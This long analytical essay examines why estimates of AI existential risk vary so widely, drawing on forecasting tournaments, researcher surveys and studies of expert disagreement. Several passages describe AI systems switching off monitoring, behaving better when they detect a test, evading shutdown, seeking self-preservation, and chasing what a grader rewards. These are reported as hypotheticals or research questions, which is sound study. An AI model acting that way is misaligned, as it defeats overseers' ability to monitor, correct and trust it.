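# Why AI existential risk is hard to analyse: technical and non-technical obstacles compared

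## What is being estimated, and the two kinds of obstacle

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or drastically and permanently reduce humanity's future prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the concern from the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, through the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work from 2002 onwards made it systematic. In 2023, senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable systems, signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

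Experts still disagree about the size of the risk. The commentator Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes a set of expert estimates from 2022 of the probability of extinction by 2100. They range from 0.1% to 100% and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. This thousandfold difference may arise because the subject is hard to analyse, since the systems in question do not exist yet and nobody has seen the event. It may also arise because the people and organisations involved have secrets, interests, allegiances and rivals. Both explanations are probably true to some degree. A third possible explanation is that people who say "10%" and "50%" are often talking about different things.

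### The terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Permanent loss of control to AI counts as one. An existential risk is the possibility of such a catastrophe. This wording is close to that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes the second kind of catastrophe as an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Bostrom's older definition concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humanity. If humans died out and benign machines carried on, this would clearly meet Ord's definition, but it is debatable whether it would meet Bostrom's.

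Whether a risk counts as existential depends more on permanence than on the death toll. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects around a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. Permanent disempowerment could therefore be existential without killing anyone. Extinction in the strict sense is a narrower category still. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an event that killed billions would not qualify if some humans survived, and that people are scattered across the globe and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees.

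Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Grey and Segerie distinguish it from misuse, where people deliberately do harm with a system that may work as designed, and from systemic risk, where harm comes from the way many systems fit into an economy or political order and no single actor intends it. They add that most real cases would mix the three.

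Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, an AI system far more capable than people acts abruptly and people cannot stop it. The case for this usually rests on two of Bostrom's theses: that a system at any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and remove obstacles. A machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible might then get rid of the humans who could switch it off. On the accumulative route, disinformation, cyberattacks, concentrated power and economic disruption each do limited damage, but together they wear down institutions' capacity to absorb shocks, until a further stress causes an irreversible collapse. Ord describes a true existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, and anyone who takes that description literally will leave the accumulative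 route out of their estimate.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The immediate difficulty is that people use the term for different outcomes, dates and conditions. A separate difficulty is defining what a probability means for an event of this kind.

### The estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. They all answered the same questions with the same dates, wrote out their reasoning, and could earn money by persuading others. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive.

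The median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. For an AI-caused catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The wider results in Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* show the same pattern for extinction from all causes together, with medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Among individual causes, the gap in percentage points was widest for AI. Forecasting Research Institute's later *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, which weakens the case for siding with the superforecasters because of their record.

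AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, gets higher numbers. It published its fourth survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the project removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%; a year earlier the median had been 5%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

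The mean is so far above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania reports a 25th percentile of 1%, a median of 10% and a 75th percentile of 25%. So a fairly relaxed researcher and a fairly worried one can differ by a factor of 25 without either being an outlier. The sample also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts took its list.

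The XPT experts' 3% and the AI researchers' 10% are not directly comparable, because the two groups answered different questions. The XPT figure is for extinction by 2100. The general AI Impacts question, which *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reproduces, concerns "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and specifies no date.

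### How much of the spread is verbal

Public statements are less precise than surveys about what is being estimated. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The article's summary changes the period to "this decade", which shortens it from ten years to about four. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Both figures appear in the notes to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s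 human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), gives no number and refers to a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, which is a different outcome from extinction.

Even identical probabilities can mislead readers when they refer to different outcomes. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives two 10% figures a few lines apart. The one from Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is for AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade. The other, from more than 270 experts in a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, is for over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody adds further safeguards. A person could accept the second figure and still think extinction is close to impossible.

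How far can such differences move an answer? For dates there is good evidence from FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which in 2026 forecast, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains, a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians:

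| Deadline | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| By 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| By 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

Changing the deadline alone changes the experts' figure about seventeenfold, far more than the two groups differ in any row. Conditions have a smaller effect here. When FRI told both groups to assume rapid AI progress, their probabilities roughly doubled. People can also disagree about what counts as "caused by AI". One participant thought that deaths on this scale would most plausibly result from human decisions, with AI in a supporting role, and it is not obvious which of these cases to count.

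The effect of a single word is harder to isolate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the AI Impacts question and added the word "unimpeded". The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. But the Harvard respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, they picked from bands instead of writing a number, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. The added word may therefore explain much of the difference or almost none of it.

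The answer format may matter more than any of this. In a survey of the public connected with the XPT, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's own participants, who mostly had settled views or practice with probabilities. That seems reasonable, but an effect much smaller than a millionfold could still be large.

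A worked example shows how definitions alone can change a risk estimate. Suppose a forecaster with fixed beliefs gives an 80% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2100. This matches the median expert's probability, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If advanced AI does arrive by 2100, she thinks there is a 5% chance that it causes extinction by that date and a further 10% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity without killing everyone. Without advanced AI, she sees no risk of either. If the world reaches 2100 with no such catastrophe, she gives a 10% chance of one later, and extinction again accounts for a third of that risk. She puts the chance that advanced AI ever arrives at 90%.

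By 2100, her chance of extinction is 0.8 × 5% = 4%, and her chance of any existential catastrophe is 0.8 × 15% = 12%. The 88% of cases without a catastrophe by 2100 add 0.88 × 10%, or about 9 percentage points, to her chance of one ever happening, and a third of those points are for extinction. Dividing by the chance that advanced AI arrives gives the figures conditional on its arrival.

| What she is asked for | Extinction | Any existential catastrophe |
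|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 4% | 12% |
| By 2100, if advanced AI arrives by then | 5% | 15% |
| Ever | 7% | 21% |
| Ever, if advanced AI ever arrives | 8% | 23% |

She could honestly give any of the eight numbers in answer to "what is your P(doom)?", and the largest is nearly six times the smallest. If "concerned" means putting the risk by 2100 at around 10% or more, and "skeptical" means putting it at around 1% or less, she counts as concerned by the numbers in the right-hand column and as neither by those in the left-hand column.

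A sixfold difference is large, but much smaller than a thousandfold one. The experts Hanania describes were all estimating extinction by 2100, so differences in outcome and date cannot explain the range of their estimates. The XPT groups' estimates differed by a factor of eight on a question with a fixed outcome and deadline. Two people can still read "severe disempowerment" differently or have different routes to catastrophe in mind, but careful readers have doubted that definitions explain the large gaps. In the discussion under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one commenter considered whether researchers at an earlier conference had given a low figure because their question covered only extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI, which they might have seen as less than a quarter of the total risk. The commenter thought this explanation unlikely. Wording probably accounts for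 much of the confusion between headlines, but only a modest share of the disagreement between people who have considered the same question.

### Technical and non-technical obstacles

A technical obstacle is a difficulty that would remain even if everyone involved were candid, disinterested and willing to cooperate. A non-technical obstacle is a difficulty that comes from people and organisations, and would remain if the relevant facts could be known but those people and organisations stayed as they are. "Technical" is broader than engineering here. For example, the lack of past cases from which to estimate a base rate is a technical obstacle, even though engineering could not fix it.

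Both kinds of obstacle include some that stop people from finding out how large the risk is and others that stop them from doing anything about it.

| | Blocks knowing | Blocks acting |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Nobody has a record of AI-caused existential catastrophes to count | Engineers have no proven method for giving a superhuman system the aims they intend |
| Non-technical | A laboratory keeps a worrying test result to itself | Companies that accept the danger keep building because they fear that rivals will overtake them |

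Hinton illustrates the top left cell. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he told the BBC "Nobody knows how to estimate it", and that he also called 10% a not unreasonable estimate. He is already being candid, so more candour would not help. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, illustrates the bottom right. He wrote that people there understand the stakes well but "are locked in a race to get there first". Irving disputes part of this. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports his view that the companies overstate how far they face a pure coordination problem, and that any of them could stop on its own. If he is right, the obstacle comes more from what the companies want than from pressure by their rivals, but it stays in the same cell.

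The secret test result is harder to classify than the table suggests. Suppose a laboratory finds that its newest model tries to switch off its monitoring in three runs out of a hundred, and publishes nothing. The secrecy is a non-technical obstacle, because the laboratory could remove it by publishing the result. It also blocks action, since a regulator cannot respond to a result it has never seen, but it does so only by blocking knowledge, so it belongs in the knowledge column. Publishing the result would still leave a technical obstacle, because the three runs might reveal a dangerous disposition or a quirk of the test, and the laboratory's own staff may not know which. Outsiders cannot begin to work on that question while the result is secret.

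Calling an obstacle "non-technical" also does not imply that anyone is behaving badly. The laboratory may have held the result back because the details would help an attacker. That is a respectable reason, but the obstacle is still non-technical because it depends on there being people who would misuse the information. It is also possible to mistake a technical obstacle for a non-technical one. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would, the effect resembles concealment, but it belongs in the top row because it would persist even if all researchers were perfectly honest.

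## What the experts disagree about

People who answer the same question about extinction, with the same deadline, can give estimates that differ by a factor of eight or more. One side may have missed some of the other's arguments. The two sides may also expect different things of the next few years or the next few centuries, trust different kinds of argument, or care about different outcomes. The explanation matters because someone who has missed an argument can read it, and someone with a different forecast can wait for evidence, but neither would do much to resolve a difference in values.

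*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most thorough attempt to tell these explanations apart. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. FRI ran it in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to the XPT, and a journal version of the paper appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

FRI recruited eleven skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), all of whom had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study. For eight weeks the participants made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each also had a call with someone from the other group, in which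 they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The experts were estimating the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined this as extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, leaves either fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This is narrower than the usual definition because it excludes a permanent loss of control to AI if enough people and enough of the economy survive.

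| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, but argument seems to have caused little of this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six credited the response of governments and the public to AI that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Estimates also varied widely around the medians. The most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant ended with almost the same estimate, while the skeptics' estimates spanned a factor of 20,000.

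FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how common either view is. The study is useful because it helps explain why the gap persisted.

### Do skeptics know the arguments?

After the XPT, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides the best survey evidence for this kind of explanation. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% responded, and the final sample was 111. Two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

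The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to think that self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These clusters are correlations and don't divide the sample neatly in two. For example, 43% agreed that the risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both.

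Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence (Bostrom's thesis that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself) or had only heard the name. Only 21% knew it fairly well or well. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't fit the detailed results.) 58% had little or no familiarity with scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

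Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. This could be true, but the survey's correlation is too weak to establish it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence has a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The direction of causation is also unclear, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a fellowship in the field, so they would know the vocabulary and be worried about the risk even if reading had never changed anyone's mind. The response rate was 10%, so interest in the subject may also have affected who replied.

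Respondents may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half (51%) expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, though most of them can't have known the standard name for the argument well. The concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts. If we infer from Field's data that ignorance of safety research causes skepticism, the same reasoning implies that ignorance of machine learning causes concern.

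A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field tried this on a small scale by randomly assigning respondents one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but Field could not show a significant effect. The reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so this is weak evidence either way.

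The adversarial collaboration was a much stronger test. FRI asked the skeptics to read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a prominent proponent of concern, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. At the end, participants in each group wrote down the best arguments on both sides. The concerned participants correctly reported that the skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for high risk was mostly theoretical. The skeptics correctly reported that their opponents thought alignment was difficult, progress was fast and AI developers had incentives to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding isn't the main cause of the disagreement.

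The Forecasting Research Institute study's treatment of the skeptics may be slightly too generous. In the discussion under the institute's summary, one reader noticed that the skeptics' account of the other side omitted the concerned group's argument that avoiding extinction would also require many things to go right. The omission is important because this argument directly answers the skeptics' point about how many things would have to go wrong. Still, after 80 hours of work, the median skeptic's estimate had moved by 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance may explain the views of a machine-learning researcher who has never looked into the subject, but it doesn't explain these eleven skeptics' views well.

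### Cruxes and the value of information

Perhaps the two groups disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should have been able to name near-term questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas for such questions, called cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, with longer forecasts on four questions.

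Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by their value of information, which is how much a person can expect the answer to change their estimate. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and thinks that a certain question has a 25% chance of a yes. After a yes, she would put the risk at 32%, and after a no, at 16%. These numbers have to fit together, because her present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might have later:

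0.25 × 32% + 0.75 × 16% = 8% + 12% = 20%

She therefore can't expect in advance to move up or down, but she can expect to move. She has a 25% chance of moving 12 points and a 75% chance of moving 4, for an average of 6 points.

Is that a lot? The best possible question would be whether the catastrophe happens. An infallible answer would move her by 80 points with probability 20%, and by 20 points with probability 80%, which is 32 points on average. By this simple measure, the crux is worth about 19% as much as an infallible answer. But Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic measure, because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Their published figures match the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, entropy, which for a probability p is:

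−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At 20%, her uncertainty is 0.722 bits. It would be 0.904 bits after a yes, since 32% is closer to an even chance, and 0.634 bits after a no. The average is 0.25 × 0.904 + 0.75 × 0.634 = 0.702 bits, so the answer would remove about 0.020 bits on average, or 2.8% of her uncertainty. That is more than the median score of either group's top-ranked question, which was 2.43% for the concerned group and 1.15% for the skeptics.

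The table gives median answers for four of the cruxes. Each is a group median, so the figures don't average out as one person's answers would.

| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Skeptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
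| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first row describes the best crux for bringing the groups together, which is whether METR, an organisation that assesses AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find this combination of abilities in the most advanced models. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, or about 5%. The skeptics tended to discount theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned participants would be somewhat reassured by years of progress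 without one. Even so, a yes would move the median skeptic only from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase that would still leave nearly all of the gap in percentage points.

Other commonly debated questions were even less useful, with no value to the median member of either group: whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, whether the US government would require testing before deployment, and whether AI would become a partisan issue.

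Stubbornness doesn't fully explain this. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, because that possibility alone would make the average higher than 0.1%. Seventy years would also remain between 2030 and 2100. FRI asked about the cruxes one at a time, so the results don't show how people would react if several surprising things happened together. The two groups may also have imagined different events for the same question. For example, a worried person may take "resists shutdown" to mean an AI defying a government, while a skeptic may picture something that only technically meets the criteria.

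The most valuable question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%, while the skeptics wouldn't change theirs. The skeptics cared about what superforecasters would think, and the concerned group gave this some weight too, though less than the alignment researchers' views. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of surprising new information. That would be reasonable, but the study can't distinguish it from conformity or group loyalty.

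### The next thousand years

Near-term expectations explain little of the disagreement, so the groups must differ more about what happens later. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely to arrive by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

FRI also asked how likely a wider set of bad outcomes was over the next thousand years: AI causes human extinction, misaligned AI halves the population, or AI lowers human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median probability of at least one of these was 30% among the skeptics and 40% among the concerned group, although the two groups' estimates for this century differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The concerned group put most of their thousand-year probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs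 more evenly over the whole period.

This near agreement appeared after FRI both extended the deadline and added outcomes. Another FRI question helps to separate the effects of these changes. It asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the medians were 1% and 32%. Relaxing the requirement that nearly everyone must die therefore makes the ratio between the medians much smaller, but widens the gap to 31 percentage points, compared with about 25 for existential catastrophe at the start of the study and 20 at the end. The longer deadline probably explains most of the near agreement, although the comparison is imperfect because the 60% question leaves out low well-being.

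The two groups' timelines differ most clearly on when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected AI to surpass people at most economically relevant mental work within the century, but expected people to stay in charge for another 350 years after that. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical capabilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. The Forecasting Research Institute offers only a preliminary explanation of this gap and lists it among the questions for further research. It may well be the most important question the study left open, because skeptics who came to expect humans to lose control soon after powerful AI arrived would have much less reason for their skepticism.

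Besides timing, the groups' long-term disagreements included how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

### Trust in long arguments

The fourth hypothesis was that the disagreement reflects differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began with the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which are hard to judge because nobody can test them as a whole.

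The last row of the table illustrates this. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 most people who had thought carefully about alignment would agree on a theoretical solution. If that happened, the concerned group's median would fall to 2%, while the skeptics' wouldn't change. The skeptics may have less respect for theory, or they may not trust the panel that would decide whether the solution counted, since the concerned group would choose it.

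Readers of the Institute's summary questioned whether "worldview" was the right word. One asked whether the concerned participants also trusted long arguments on other subjects. If they trusted them only on AI, that might just be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. Another thought the difference came from the positions being argued. Skeptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, whereas anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will be different, which usually takes several steps. A third accepted this but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was strong evidence against it.

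The second reader's explanation seems plausible, and the study can't rule it out. The two groups gave different weight to multi-step arguments about AI, which might reflect a general difference in how they think, but nobody has yet shown that. FRI would like to know whether the same difference would appear in other debates.

### Where stated arguments part

All of this comes from 22 people in an unusual setting. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied a much larger body of material, from guests on 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's case into five types of premise: factual (what is or was true), forecast (what will be true), causal (what leads to what), evaluative (what is good or bad) and definitional (what a term means).

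The models extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, except pairs from the same speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, no one could consistently hold both conclusions. For each of these pairs, the models looked for incompatible premises and marked a disagreement as a root if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

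| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | about 4% | about 5.5% |

The second column of figures gives the shares we would expect if speakers were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise. Forecasts account for more than twice their expected share of the root disagreements, and facts for about half of theirs. Values account for 11.1%, which is also less than expected. The method can detect disputes about values. In the same podcast's discussions of AI companionship, evaluative claims made up a third of the disagreements the models found.

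Field illustrates how far experts diverge with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the probability of catastrophe is effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. On a podcast, LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligent system.

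LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually. He thinks engineers will first build a system about as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go, much as they made turbojets safe by refining the design over decades. He also argues that many groups will be building AI at once, so the good systems can be used against any that go rogue, and that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy compares a permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would have to be the most complex software ever written and stay free of bugs for a century or more, while modifying itself and dealing with malicious people. He adds that verification can never reach complete certainty, and that an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to correct a mistake.

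The models found seven disagreements here and classed three as roots. The first is about a forecast of whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four others depend on it, including whether iterative guardrails can work. The second is a causal question about whether good AIs could make failures recoverable. The third, classed as factual, is about whether the history of countermeasures applies to risks that allow no recovery. Koçak and colleagues describe all three as specific, researchable questions and say that the two men's values don't clash, since both regard extinction as unacceptable.

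This reading of the exchange is helpful, but some of its classifications are debatable. Yampolskiy's premise for the first root is that systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves. LeCun could accept that and still expect gradual progress. In both the second and third roots, LeCun opposes the premise that there is no second chance, so these roots may be less independent than the label suggests. The two men's values may also match less closely than it seems. LeCun says the risk is manageable and Yampolskiy says safety can't be guaranteed. Both could be right, and they would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable in return for the benefits of AI. Their agreement that extinction is unacceptable doesn't settle that question, which is partly one of values.

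The data have limits too. They come from one podcast, whose host chose the guests. Language models summarised the transcripts, extracted the arguments and filled in unstated premises. The last step matters most for values, because speakers left 42.5% of evaluative premises unstated. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. Their check covered the extraction, but not how the models classified the disagreements, which also affects the headline percentages. Finally, the arguments people gave in public may not be the reasons they hold their views.

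Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme also doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good grounds for a belief. In another of their examples, the investor Marc Andreessen rejects existential risk arguments because they make no testable predictions. He is objecting to the kind of argument rather than to any one premise. FRI found the same sort of difference between its two groups. Disagreements of this kind could be spread across several of the five types in the podcast data, so the table may understate how much of the dispute is about evidence and method.

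### Forecasts, causes and values

All three studies fit the view that experts disagree much more about what will happen and why than about what would be good, but only Koçak and colleagues designed a study that could easily have found the opposite. FRI's adversarial collaboration asked for the probability of a precisely defined event. Someone who cares twice as much about future generations has no reason to give a different probability, so the cruxes would hardly reveal a difference in values even if it were large. The collaboration is therefore fairly weak support for Koçak and colleagues' result, although they cite it as independent support.

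Field's survey is only slightly more informative. Its clearest question about values was whether some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own sake. 57% agreed, but respondents' answers were only weakly related to their other beliefs. Their views on how soon anyone should build artificial general intelligence were closely related to how seriously they took the risk, but those views combine a forecast with a preference. The "tool" and "agent" clusters mostly concern how AI systems will behave, which fits the causal disagreements on the podcast better than a moral conflict.

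Remarks that FRI's participants made in passing are better evidence against a clash of values. Many of the skeptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought policymakers should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. These don't sound like people who give low estimates because they care less about the outcome. The remarks come from a few volunteers, though, and people who agree on the stakes could still disagree about which benefits to give up for safety.

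If the dispute is mainly about forecasts and causes, evidence should in principle reduce it. Koçak and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this, expecting people to update their forecasts as evidence accumulates and research to narrow the causal disagreements. The adversarial collaboration suggests progress will be slow, since the forecasts that divided the groups most were about decades or centuries after 2030, and resolving the best near-term question would close only a twentieth of the gap. Most of FRI's questions will have answers by 2030, showing which group made the better short-term forecasts. FRI leaves open how much that should change confidence in the same group's estimate for 2100.

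## Forecasting the abilities of systems not yet built

An estimate of the risk by 2100 depends on what AI systems will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, and what they will aim at. People often fail to separate these three forecasts. "Superintelligence by 2030" gives an ability and a date but not an aim, though it sounds like a warning. Someone could accept it and expect the superintelligence to be obedient, or expect superintelligence only in 2090 and still think it will kill everyone.

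Past trends are much more useful for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, and when, than for forecasting what goals they will have. Researchers have tested successive systems for years and can plot the scores, but nobody has a comparable series for goals. Two systems with very different goals could get the same mark in a mathematics exam. If Bostrom is right that a system at any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, we could forecast a system's abilities perfectly and still not know its goals. How systems behave is some evidence of their goals, although a system that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

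A system can also become more capable while getting worse at doing what its user wants. In the blog post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, a fault he had thought was in the past. He also suspects that it pursues whatever an automated grader would reward. This is one reviewer's opinion, and misunderstanding an instruction isn't the same as having other aims. But if he is right, rising test scores would not have revealed the problem.

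### The forecasters' record

Some of the XPT's forecasts of ability can now be checked. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, including four about AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned in 2022 to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
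| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

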